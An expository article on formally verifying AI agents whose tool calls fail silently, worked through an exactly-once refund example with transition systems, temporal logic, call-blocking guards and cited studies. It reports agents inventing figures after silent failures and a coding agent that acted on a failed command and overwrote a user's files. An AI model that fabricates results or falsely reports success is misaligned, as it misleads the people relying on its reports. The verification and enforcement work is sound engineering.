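# Formal verification of AI agents that cannot always see whether their tool calls worked

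## Why a tool's response may not show what the tool did

Formal verification establishes, by mathematical proof or exhaustive computer search, that every possible run of a model satisfies a stated property. A model here is a precise description of the situations a system can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. Engineers have applied formal verification to computer chips and network protocols for decades. Applying it to AI agents is more recent, and it is awkward because an agent often cannot see whether its actions worked.

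Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, a definition chosen after collecting 211 from readers and explained in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*. A tool is an outside program or service, such as a database, a payment service or a computer's command line. The language model produces only text, so it cannot operate tools directly. Instead, it can write a request to run a certain tool with certain inputs. A separate program, the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the language model then writes its next request or stops. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the language model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

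Each such request is a tool call. It has an effect, which is what it changes in the world, and a response, which is what the agent gets back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying the flight is booked. The agent can say this even if the airline's database contains no reservation.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r the response, S the true state of the world before the call and S′ the true state after it. They call a tool atomic if the response faithfully reflects the change from S to S′, written r ≡ (S → S′). An atomic tool can still fail. For example, a payment service that rejects an expired card, changes nothing and returns an error reporting this is atomic, because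 the agent can tell from the response that no payment was made. They argue that much of the research on tool-using language models has assumed this faithfulness, which real services often lack.

### One invoice, one refund

Suppose an agent must refund an invoice exactly once. It has one tool that sends a refund request to a payment service and another that lists the refunds already on the invoice. Refund requests sometimes time out, meaning the harness receives no answer within a fixed period and returns an error.

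The task is hard only if a repeated request does harm. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces a simulated billing service for testing agents, in which a second refund request for the same charge has no further effect. The payment service in this example instead books every refund request that reaches it as a new refund.

Suppose an agent requests a refund for a customer and gets a timeout. The request may never have arrived, in which case the agent should send it again. Or the service may have booked the refund and only the confirmation was lost, in which case a second request would pay the customer twice. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) concludes that if two states of the world produce the same observation but call for different next steps, better reasoning cannot guarantee the right step. A stronger language model may be better at guessing which state is more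 likely, but it still has to guess because it never received the information that would distinguish them.

Before doing anything else, the agent can list the refunds on the invoice to check whether its call took effect. This kind of follow-up query is called a read-back. A read-back often shows whether the call worked, but it is itself a tool call whose response can be misleading, and it misses any effect that happens later.

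### Seven ways for effect and response to come apart

The table gives the main cases, with an example of each.

| Case | What the agent sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request lost | A timeout | The refund request never reaches the payment service. |
| Response lost | A timeout | The service books the refund, and its confirmation disappears on the way back. |
| Late commit | A timeout | The request sits in a queue, and the service books the refund after the agent has stopped waiting. |
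| Partial execution | A timeout or a success | An agent sends ten refunds as one batch, and the service books five. |
| Double delivery | A success | The network delivers one refund request twice, and the service books both copies. |
| Stale read | An out-of-date answer | The agent lists the refunds from a copy of the database that does not yet hold the newest one. |
| Success without action | A success | A delete command asks for confirmation, receives none, deletes nothing and exits normally. |

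Most of these are silent failures, in which a call's effect differs from the intended one and the response does not show it. Lost responses and stale reads are exceptions. In the lost-response case, the refund went through as intended, and a stale read has no effect at all. The table includes them because they leave the agent just as badly informed.

At the moment of a timeout, a lost request, a lost response and a late commit look the same to the agent. Li's test environment ensures this by returning the same response, byte for byte, in all three cases. The late commit is the worst of them, because even a careful agent that checks before retrying will find no refund, since none has been made yet, and will send a second request while the first is still pending.

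Some message systems resend a request until they receive an acknowledgement, so one request can arrive twice. An agent that made one call and got one success message sees nothing that would prompt it to check for double delivery. Partial execution can be just as hard to notice. According to Mansoor and colleagues, a service may return a success code when it has applied only some of the changes in a compound request.

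Stale reads happen because large services keep several copies of their data and update them one after another. A query that reaches a copy that hasn't been updated yet returns old data, usually from a couple of minutes earlier. The delay can differ between queries on the same service. In Li's environment, the list of recent support tickets is always current, but search results for the same tickets lag by 120 seconds.

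Queries can also go wrong with no delay involved. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of one search to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. Asked for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 staff, in the vendor's own notation, the service returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of the vendor's term "vp" it returned none. With a hyphen in the size range where the vendor uses a comma it returned 160,884, which is also the number it returned with the size condition left out altogether. The service had thrown the condition away. All four responses carried HTTP 200, the standard web code for success, and agents that met failures of this sort invented a figure in 12% of cases. (Several of the authors work for Monid, the company whose platform carried the calls, and the sample contains only services available through it. That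 is a reason for care about how common the problem is, though hardly about whether it exists.)

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) define a silent API failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. An API is the interface a service offers to other programs. Of the 15 public research APIs they probed, 11 produced at least one silent failure. Some APIs ignored a misnamed filter, some dropped a filter whose value contained a typo, and some returned fewer records than requested without any notice.

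These faults in reading matter for refunds because the agent relies on reading to recover from a timeout. If it tries to list the refunds for its invoice but gets the invoice filter's name wrong, a service that ignores unknown filters will return every customer's refunds. The agent may well mistake one of them for its own, conclude that the job is done and leave the customer without a refund.

Command-line programs commonly report success without acting, and *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to what the harness connects to a command's input. Many commands prompt for a reply before they act. If the harness has closed the input, the command reads an end-of-file instead of a reply. Some commands then fall back on a default, do nothing and exit with status 0, the code for success. For example, `rm -i` leaves the files it was told to delete in place, and `docker system prune`,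 which should clear out unused data, removes nothing. In all, 18 of the 156 invocations tested with closed input reported success without doing what was requested. A command can also proceed without a reply, as when `ssh-keygen`, which makes cryptographic keys, writes a key with an empty passphrase.

If the harness keeps the input open instead, most of these commands wait until something stops them. The same language model issuing the same command can therefore get a false report of success under one harness and no response for a long time under another. A description of the agent that omits the harness is missing part of what determines the response.

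According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a case from July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI had tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. It then ran commands to move his files into the missing folder, which overwrote all but one of them. A press account in the database attributes the error to the agent, which did not recognise that the command had failed. The evidence is Gupta's own report, which does not establish whether the tool's response hid the failure or the agent misread a response that showed it. Only a hidden failure would be silent in the sense used here. In either case, checking the disk before the first move would have saved the files.

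### Proof and testing

Testers usually find out how an agent copes with these problems by giving it a task, letting it run, and grading either the record of what it did or the state of the world afterwards. Since a language model's output varies from run to run, one attempt is weak evidence. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Testing can be very thorough. For example, Li graded 25,930 runs, covering nine language models and twelve kinds of fault.

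Even so, testing only measures the runs that took place. Suppose some sequence of faults makes the refund agent pay twice in one run out of 10,000. A thousand tests would have about a 90% chance of missing the error. At a company that processes a million refunds a year, an agent that passed all those tests would still make roughly a hundred double payments.

Formal verification covers all runs of the model, including rare ones. The refund task is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose the agent's rule is to resend the request once after a timeout and then stop. Suppose also that a request has only three possible outcomes: it gets lost, the service books the refund and the confirmation arrives, or the service books the refund and the confirmation gets lost. If the first confirmation arrives, the agent stops, which gives one run. If it doesn't, there are two possible reasons for the timeout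 and three possible outcomes for the second request, which gives six more. Of these seven runs, four end with one refund, one ends with none, and two end with a double refund. The rule therefore fails, regardless of how likely each run is. A run that breaks the property is called a counterexample, and it shows the designer exactly what went wrong.

Real systems have too many possible runs to check by hand, so programs called model checkers search them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists the model checkers SPIN and NuSMV, as well as Dafny and Coq, which support proof instead of search. The survey defines the verification task as deciding whether an agent's plan, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies a safety property. For the refund agent, the check must also cover how the tools behave, because the same two requests can produce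 one refund or two depending on what the network does with them.

Besides running tests, Li proved a result about services that have no protection against repeated requests and no known limit on how late a request may take effect. If an agent follows a rule that relies only on what it observes, and that rule always gets the job done within some fixed time when the original request is lost, then a long enough delay will make the agent act twice. Tests could not establish this, because the result covers every rule an agent could follow, including those of agents nobody has built yet.

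A verified result holds only for the model and its assumptions. Suppose the refund agent follows a more careful rule and, after a timeout, lists the refunds and resends the request only if the list is empty. If the only possible failure is a lost request or response, and the list is always up to date, no run of the model contains two refunds. But if the first refund can commit after the agent has checked the list, the same rule can produce two refunds. Dantas and colleagues warn that verification may rest on an inaccurate model, and that the stated property may fail to capture what people meant by it.

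No one has a usable description of everything a large language model might write, so verification tends to cover the software around the model. Yang and colleagues, for instance, model-checked the protocol their tool uses to send input to a running command, interrupt it and report on it. They could describe that protocol as a finite-state machine, and they left the language model unmodified.

Verifying an agent that cannot fully see what its calls have done takes seven steps. The designer first models the agent and its tools, then states the property to verify, here that the invoice receives exactly one refund. The third step is to set the failure assumption, which defines what the tools may do wrong, such as whether requests can arrive late and how many faults can occur in one run. The fourth is to work out the agent's knowledge, meaning the situations that remain possible given everything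 it has observed, because the agent cannot follow a rule that depends on anything more. The fifth is to check whether the property holds, by exhaustive search or by calculating probabilities. If the check finds a counterexample, the sixth step is to repair the agent's rule or the service's interface and run the check again. The last step is enforcement, because a language model may depart from the rule that passed the check, and another program has to stop it when it does.

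## Modelling the agent and its tools as a transition system

A labelled transition system describes what a system can do as a set of states, a starting state, and labelled steps between states. Robert Keller used the idea in *Formal Verification of Parallel Programs* (1976), and most model checkers still work on some version of it. In *PAT-Agent*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write such a system as ⟨S, Act, →, s₀⟩, where S is the set of states, Act is the set of labels that an observer can see, → is the transition relation, and s₀ is the starting state. The transition relation lists the permitted steps, each consisting of a state, a label and a next state. A run is a path that starts at s₀ and follows permitted steps.

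Some steps, such as a late commit, have no label visible to an outside observer. Robin Milner used τ for such silent steps in *A Calculus of Communicating Systems* (1980), and the notation is still used.

The transition relation may also be nondeterministic, meaning that several steps can share a state and a label but lead to different next states. Modelling a timeout requires this, but some formal descriptions of agents don't allow it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a tool as a function that takes the tool's current state and a call, and returns one output and one new state. This works for checking the order of an agent's calls, which is the paper's purpose, but a function cannot represent a timeout that might mean three different things, or a change that happens between two calls. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does use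 a transition relation, in a system that rolls agents back after a failure, but it assumes that failures are observable and leaves silent ones out of scope.

The agent and the service are easier to describe separately and then combine. In a parallel composition, the two systems take a step together when both have its label, and otherwise each moves on its own. The refund agent and the payment service (with the network between them) share the labels for tool calls. The silent steps belong to the service alone, so they can occur between any two steps of the agent, and a model checker has to try every ordering.

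In each tool call, the agent chooses the call and the environment determines the outcome. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes this for probabilistic models, in which the agent picks an action and the next state is drawn at random. A designer can improve the agent's rule but cannot control the network, so a rule is correct only if the property being verified holds for every outcome the environment might produce.

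### The refund model

A state of the refund model is a pair (n, p), where n is the number of refunds the service has booked on the invoice and p is the number of requests that the agent has sent and the service will book later. Every run starts in (0, 0).

If the agent requests a refund and the response is "ok", the system moves from (n, p) to (n+1, p). If the response is a timeout, there are three possible next states:

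- (n+1, p), if the service booked the refund and the response got lost
- (n, p+1), if the request is still in flight
- (n, p), if the request got lost

All three steps carry the same label because the agent sees the same thing each time. Whenever p is at least 1, a late commit can occur as a silent step from (n, p) to (n+1, p−1). A read-back returns n and changes nothing. The agent can also end its part in the run by reporting "done" or escalating to a person. Silent steps can still follow, so a second refund can still go through after the agent reports "done" in (1, 1).

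The table shows the part of the model that matters for a single refund.

| State | Refund call, "ok" | Refund call, timeout | Silent step | Read-back returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0) | none | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1), (0, 2) or (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (1, 0) | none | 1 |
| (0, 2) | not followed | not followed | (1, 1) | 0 |
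| (1, 1) | not followed | not followed | (2, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 0) | not followed | not followed | none | 2 |

The table omits refund calls from states where n + p has reached 2, because the total never decreases. A refund call leaves it unchanged or raises it by one, and a silent step only moves a request from p to n. In state (0, 2), the list of refunds is still empty, but two refunds are already in progress and no step in the model cancels either of them.

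A read-back returns 0 in both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the agent cannot use it to tell a lost request from one in flight. Real agents do seem unable to tell from a timeout what happened. Li compared pairs of test runs that differed only in whether a timed-out request had taken effect. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs. It was the same in 82% of repeated runs of the same situation, so the hidden difference had no visible influence on what agents did.

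The model has no clock, so a silent step may occur immediately or after any number of further actions by the agent. This suits a service with no known limit on how late a request can take effect. To model a known limit, a designer would have to add time to the state.

### How to represent the language model

The payment service is now modelled as a system with a handful of rules, but a language model cannot be written down that way. The four common ways around this differ in how much they assume about the language model.

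*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) represents the language model as a procedure with no body that returns some action of the permitted type, so the proof tool Dafny has to show that the property holds whichever action is returned. Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and proved that the software between the language model and its tools allows file reads only inside one folder, calls only approved tools and stops after a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Most of the effort went into writing the specifications and proofs, for which they used language models, at 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens a run.

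A proof of this kind still holds if the language model is replaced by a better one or a malicious one, but it requires every effect the agent can have to pass through the verified software. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes much the same assumption. It does not model the inside of the language model and needs only a harness that can intercept each tool call before it reaches a service. Moon and Varshney add that the interface has to be narrow. Little can be proved about an agent that is permitted to run any command.

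When the refund agent can choose any action, the check fails immediately. In a run with no faults, the agent requests a refund, gets "ok", requests another and gets "ok" again.

A fair objection is that such a counterexample describes an agent nobody uses. Li's agents produced no duplicates in runs without faults. If a checker keeps returning runs in which the agent does something absurd, the designer learns little about the runs that might happen. Defenders of free choice can answer that a language model's usual good behaviour is not guaranteed. *TraceFix* (2026), which checks how several agents coordinate, writes each decision of a language model as an either/or. The model checker then explores both branches, even if a particular language model would almost always take the same one.

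A more practical answer is to prevent the absurd behaviour with a guard, a program between the agent and its tools that blocks calls by fixed rules. The designer can then represent the language model as free to do anything those rules permit. Suppose the guard allows only one refund call per invoice. Since n + p starts at 0 and only a refund call can raise it, by at most one, n + p never exceeds 1 and the customer never gets two refunds. This argument covers every language model and every pattern of timeouts and delays in the refund model. However, if the request is lost, the customer gets no refund, because the guard also blocks the retry.

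Looser rules avoid some of that price, but a guard can only apply rules about things it can see. It can count calls and read n from the service. It cannot read p, so "retry only if nothing is in flight" is not a rule that anyone could enforce here. Where suitable rules exist, the loss in usefulness may be small or nil. In customer-service tests by Kamath and colleagues, enforcing the company's rules on Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of tasks it completed in compliance with them from 71.8% to 75.2%. (A task completed by breaking a rule does not count as a success on this measure, so enforcement has a head start.)

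A designer may instead want to verify one particular language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turn a state into a prompt, ask the language model for an action, add to the transition system only the states that action can lead to, and repeat this for each new state. Each state then has only one action, so the result is a Markov chain, in which every step has a given probability. A program called Storm then computes the chance of reaching a bad state. It uses the whole chain and is accurate up to a small numerical error (*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, 2026), whereas simulation estimates the chance from sampled runs.

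One of the tasks was Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross a four-by-four grid to a frisbee without falling through a hole in the ice, and slips sideways two times out of three. Four of the five language models fell in with a probability of at least 0.96, while the probability for Mistral 7B was 0. But Mistral could reach only four squares, and the shortest route to the frisbee covers seven. It avoided the holes by never getting near the frisbee. Similarly, a refund agent that never requests a refund will never pay one twice.

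The result holds for one language model with one prompt and one random seed, which Gross and colleagues fix so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Obtaining it can also be slow, because the language model has to answer in every reachable state. Gross and colleagues used small models on a single machine, and one still exceeded the five-hour limit on a simulated stock market. Their prompts describe the current state, but the refund agent must not see p. For that agent, the state would have to include everything it has observed so far, and the prompt could contain only those observations. The number of states would then grow with the length of the history.

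A company can estimate a Markov chain from records of its agent at work. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits such chains, with uncertainty intervals, to records of agents built on seven frameworks, and tests whether each chain reproduces how long the agents took to finish. All seven passed, but a chain can pass that test and still be wrong about rare events. *ProbGuard* (2025) collects runs with the aim of guaranteeing, with a chosen confidence, that the estimated probability lies within a chosen margin of the true one.

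Estimating the chain from recorded runs is probably the easiest way to include the language model's actual behaviour. It yields an estimate of how often things go wrong under conditions like those recorded. Silent failures are hard to estimate this way because the agent's log contains the word "timeout" whether the system is in (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). The estimated chain will merge these three states unless someone matches the log against the service's own records.

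For refunds, it seems best to model the agent as free to choose any action the guard allows, because even a rare double payment is a failure and companies often change their language models. Estimates from logs are still useful for other purposes, such as working out how many cases a person will have to handle.

### Filling in the model and testing it

Most of the steps in a model come from the tool's documentation. For each call, the designer lists every pair of response and next state that it can produce. This is fairly easy with Li's simulated tools because each comes with a machine-readable contract that records whether the call changes anything, whether repeating it is harmless, which query can serve as its read-back and how far that query lags behind.

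Tool documentation often omits details that the model needs. Li notes that few services publish a limit on how long a request can stay in flight. Wang looked at the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that it generally leaves each application to determine whether a retry repeats an effect. If the documentation doesn't rule an outcome in or out, it is safer to include it in the model. Including an outcome that never occurs may cause a false alarm, which someone can investigate, but verification will not raise an alarm about an outcome the model omits.

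Language models can write the first draft of the model. Zuo and colleagues had them turn plain descriptions of 40 systems into models, which a checker then compared with the answers a user expected. If the answers differed, a language model revised the draft, up to five times. This worked better than asking a language model to produce the final model in one step. One danger is that a revision can produce the expected answer by making the model less accurate. If the user expects "never two refunds" to hold, for example, deleting the late commit is one way to make it hold. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found language models can model small pieces of real software in the specification language TLA+ but struggle with large ones.

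A draft from any source needs testing against the tool. Jan Tretmans gave a precise standard for this in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs and Repetitive Quiescence* (1996), known as input-output conformance. Take any sequence σ of calls and responses that the model allows. Whatever the tool can return next, the model must allow too:

out(tool after σ) ⊆ out(model after σ)

Tretmans counts the absence of any response as an output, which suits tools that time out. The conformance condition requires the model to allow every response the tool gives, but the model may also allow responses that the tool never gives.

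Suppose a tester requests a refund on a fresh invoice, gets "ok" and then reads the list. The refund model allows this read to return only 1. If the service returns 0, the list is out of date, and the designer has to add stale reads to the model.

Faults are rare in ordinary use, so the tester has to cause them, which is called fault injection. A small program between the tester and the service can discard a request, discard a response, or delay a request until after the timeout. These are the three steps that can lead to a timeout in the refund model. Li ran 31 such tests with scripted agents. An agent that always retried produced duplicates only if the first request had taken effect. An agent that checked before retrying was correct except when the first request committed late. Since Li's services are simulated, the tests show only that the simulation behaves as intended, and a team with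 a real payment service would have to repeat them in that service's test mode.

Counterexamples also make good tests. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model checker finds a run that breaks a property and another program replays that run against live software. The fault is real if the software does the same thing; otherwise, the model may allow behaviour at that point that the software doesn't. Yang and colleagues checked the protocol by which *RECEIPT* passes input to running commands, both in a model and with real processes. When they removed a rule from the model, two model checkers each returned the shortest run that went wrong. They then switched off the relevant rules in tests with real processes and reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events. The tests passed when the rules were on.

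A model can pass such tests and still be wrong. For example, tests that delay requests by at most a minute will not reveal that a queue can hold one for an hour.

### How an omitted outcome produces a false proof

Suppose the designer of the refund model forgets the late commit. This removes the step to (n, p+1) and the silent steps, so p stays at 0 and n is the whole state. The agent follows the careful rule of checking the list before it retries, and in this smaller model it can determine the state exactly from the read-back. It sends requests only when n is 0, and each request raises n by at most one. The proof that n never reaches 2 is therefore valid for this smaller model.

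With the late commit back in the model, a checker finds this run:

(0, 0) → refund, timeout → (0, 1) → read-back, 0 → (0, 1) → refund, "ok" → (1, 1) → τ → (2, 0)

The agent followed the verified rule throughout, but the customer got two refunds. Similarly, in 297 runs with a late commit in Li's experiments, the agent resent its request within a minute of the timeout, and 69% of those runs ended with a duplicate. Li notes that earlier agent benchmarks left out late commits, so good results on them would not have revealed the problem.

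An omission can also go unnoticed in a specification that looks complete. In one experiment by Moon and Varshney, a language model wrote a specification from a template that did not fit the agent, and left one of the template's fields unwritten. A safety condition about the entries in that field then held in every state, because there were no entries. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three checks meant to catch empty specifications.

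One proposal is to check beforehand that each condition has something to apply to. For the refund model, the designer can do a simple version of this by having the checker search for a run that reaches (0, 1) before trusting any proof about the model. If there is no such run, the model contains no late commits, and a proof based on it does not apply to them.

In the refund model, "ok" always means exactly one new refund, so the model leaves out success without action and double delivery. A designer could add the first as an "ok" step that leaves (n, p) unchanged, and the second as an "ok" step to (n+2, p). The double-delivery step would make every rule the agent might follow unsafe, since a single request could then pay the customer twice. In Li's tests of double delivery, the six strongest language models produced duplicates in 74% of runs. Omitting the double-delivery step is reasonable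 only for a service that is known to discard repeated deliveries, and the designer should record the omission as an assumption next to the proof.

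## Stating the properties to be checked

A correct model of the refund agent is of little use if the property is wrong. "The customer gets exactly one refund" doesn't specify whether a refund counts if the service books it an hour after the agent has finished. A model checker needs a statement that is either true or false of each run. Designers usually write such statements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if". Logicians developed it to reason about tense, and Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, applied it to programs. He reduced program correctness to claims that something holds throughout a run and claims that one thing eventually follows another.

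Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. Its simplest formulas are facts about one state, such as n ≤ 1. The refund agent needs only two operators:

- G φ ("always φ") is true at a point in a run if φ holds there and in every later state.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds there or in some later state.

A model satisfies an LTL formula if the formula is true at the start of every run. F(n ≥ 1) therefore means that a refund happens whatever the network does, not just that one could. Leslie Lamport examined this distinction in *“Sometime” is Sometimes “Not Never”* (1980). In a logic of branching futures, "not never" can mean merely that the event happens in some possible future.

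Pnueli's logic describes infinite runs, but an agent's run normally ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTLf, the variant for finite runs, and shows that it is less expressive than it looks. For example, G F φ means that φ holds infinitely often on an infinite run, but on a finite run it means only that φ holds in the last state.

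The choice of last state can decide whether the property holds. Suppose the designer ends each run when the agent reports "done". A run that stops in (1, 1) then passes because it contains only one refund, but the second refund arrives after the run has ended. A run of the refund model should therefore continue until the agent has finished and p = 0.

### The four refund requirements

The formulas need to refer to the agent as well as the service. Let "done" be true from the moment the agent reports "done", and "ended" from the moment it reports "done" or escalates to a person.

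| Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Never two refunds | G(n ≤ 1) | Safety |
| A refund eventually | F(n ≥ 1) | Liveness |
| A true report | G(done → n = 1) | Safety |
| Exactly one refund in the end, with high probability | P≥0.99 [F(ended ∧ p = 0 ∧ n = 1)] | Probabilistic |

A safety property means that something bad never happens, so a finite part of a run is enough to violate it. For example, once n reaches 2, G(n ≤ 1) is violated whatever happens later. A liveness property means that something required eventually happens. No unfinished run can violate F(n ≥ 1), because the refund might still come.

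Issuing a refund exactly once requires a safety property, G(n ≤ 1), and a liveness property, F(n ≥ 1), where n is the number of refunds issued. Both are needed because an agent that never does anything satisfies the first, and an agent that keeps requesting refunds after every "ok" satisfies the second. F(n = 1) cannot replace them because it is also true of a run with two refunds, in which n passes through 1 on its way to 2. G(n = 1) cannot either, because it is false in the starting state, where n is 0. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in *Defining Liveness* (1985) that every property of runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

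The two halves also depend on different assumptions. No rule for the agent can guarantee F(n ≥ 1) if the network may lose every request, but lost requests cannot violate G(n ≤ 1).

In the formula for a true report, G also covers the states after the report. If the agent reports "done" in (1, 1), the report is true at that moment, but the late commit then makes n = 2 and violates the formula. An agent that always escalates satisfies the formula, because it never makes a false report. To report "done" safely, the agent has to know that n is 1 and will stay 1.

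The fourth requirement uses PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994). The formula P≥q [φ] is true in a state if runs from that state satisfy φ with probability at least q. The designer has to supply a probability for each outcome of a call. If the agent can still choose between actions, the bound has to hold for every policy, meaning every rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has observed. Once the agent has ended and p = 0, no step can change n, so the requirement concerns the final count.

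This property concerns the distribution of runs, so no single run can violate it. It also treats all failures alike. An agent that pays 1% of customers twice passes, as does one that refers 1% of invoices to a person. For a company with a million refunds a year, either agent would fail on 10,000 invoices, but the double payments would be much worse than the referrals. A company that cannot guarantee G(n ≤ 1) would probably want a separate, tighter bound on double payments, such as P≤0.0001 [F(n ≥ 2)].

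### Effects and responses

The easiest mistake is to state the property over what the agent sees. "The agent gets at most one successful refund" sounds like the requirement, and a designer who works from logs will naturally count "ok" responses. Let k be the number of "ok" responses to refund calls so far. Here is a run on which G(k ≤ 1) holds:

(0, 0) → refund, timeout → (1, 0) → refund, "ok" → (2, 0)

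The agent received one "ok", and the service booked two refunds. A model checker given G(k ≤ 1) would report no problem here.

The liveness half errs in the opposite direction, by raising a false alarm. Suppose the service books the refund, the response gets lost, and the agent then confirms the refund with a read-back. The customer has been refunded, but k is still 0, so F(k ≥ 1) is false. An agent trained or repaired to satisfy F(k ≥ 1) would send another request and cause the double payment.

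Let m be the number of refund calls the agent has made. In the refund model, every "ok" adds one refund and no call adds more than one, so

k ≤ n ≤ m

Limiting the calls therefore limits n, but limiting the "ok" responses does not. G(m ≤ 1) implies G(n ≤ 1), so a guard that allows one refund call per invoice works. Both inequalities depend on the model's assumptions. The inequality k ≤ n would fail if a tool returned "ok" without acting, and n ≤ m would fail if a call were delivered twice.

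### What the record of a run can settle

The agent's log contains its calls and their responses, but not n or p. A property can be checked from the log alone only if it holds in all runs with the same log or in none of them. For example, if the agent reports "done" straight after a timeout, the report is true in state (1, 0) and false in state (0, 0), but the log is the same. Checking G(done → n = 1) therefore requires the hidden state, as does checking F(n ≥ 1) or G(n ≤ 1).

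A log can still disprove some properties that it cannot prove. If the refund list is accurate and shows two refunds, G(n ≤ 1) is false. Seeing only one refund on the list does not prove the formula true, because a request still in flight may add another.

Properties of the agent's own conduct, such as "at most two refund calls" and "no refund call after reporting done", can be checked from the log alone. Dantas and colleagues give G(tool_call → X verify_output), where X means "in the next state", which requires a check immediately after every call. The careful agent that paid twice because of a late commit had followed this kind of rule by checking the list after its timeout. Following a rule about visible events is therefore useful only if someone has shown, in a model that includes the hidden state, that the rule leads to the right effects.

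A model checker can check both kinds of property, since n and p are ordinary variables in the model. The difference matters to anyone who grades recorded runs or blocks tool calls while the agent is running.

### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for writing rules that grade recorded runs and can also block calls before they execute. Each event in a record consists of the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the event's position in the run. Built-in predicates cover which tools the agent called, how often, in what order, and with which arguments and results. The language also has the LTL operators for finite runs, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" over values in the record, so one rule can cover every file the agent opened.

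The built-in predicates apply to the whole record, so Called(cite) is true at every point of a run if the agent calls "cite" anywhere in it. With that predicate, "every search is eventually followed by a citation" would be true even if the only citation came before the search. A designer has to express order with predicates made for it, such as Before, or with a custom predicate that takes the position into account.

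A procedure is a set of rules with weights, and a run's compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers. The overall order of calls has weight 4, the order of pairs 3, the number of calls 3, the choice of branch 2, arguments taken from the prompt 1.5, and exact arguments 1. With one rule in each layer, an agent that makes a forbidden second refund call but does everything else right scores 1 − 3/14.5, or about 0.79. Partial credit is useful for training a language model, but it is a poor way to judge an agent when a single broken rule means the customer was paid twice.

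The main experiment tested seven language models on 12 kinds of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Without blocking, average compliance ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Every model did worst on the overall order of calls, passing between 11% and 69% of those checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Elkoussy and Perez think many of these failures come from shortcuts, such as sending calls in parallel that the procedure puts in sequence. These shortcuts didn't harm the answers here, but an agent that sends its read-back and its retry in parallel can't use the read-back to decide whether to retry.

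When the software blocked offending calls with a warning but let the agent override the block by repeating the same call, compliance rose for five of the seven models. Gemma-4-31B's compliance rose from 0.79 to 0.96. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also complied more, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 94% to 71%. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the compliance score as half of its reward. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78.

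All of these properties concern calls and responses. The eight tools in the benchmark do arithmetic, keep no state between calls and always return the same output for the same input, so they have no effects that a response could misreport. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that results with partial failures and unpredictable tools are an open question. For the refund agent, the language can express "at most one refund call", but not "at most one refund", because n isn't in the record. A tester with access to the payment service's own ledger could add its entries to the record after the run and write rules about them.

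### From written policy to formula

Companies write their refund policies in plain language, and someone has to turn them into formulas. Elkoussy and Perez avoid this translation by writing their rules directly in terms of tool calls, but experts still have to write those rules. Language models can do the translation, but they often produce well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write valid LTL more than 90% of the time. In the study they cite for whether the formulas also had the right meaning, 44.4% did, or 86.1% when a person could resolve ambiguities. The reported gap between validity and correctness is wider for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's descriptions were valid but only 24.8% were correct, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Dantas and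 colleagues warn against comparing the PDDL and LTL figures, which come from different tests, and give the PDDL result their lowest certainty rating because it rests on a single benchmark.

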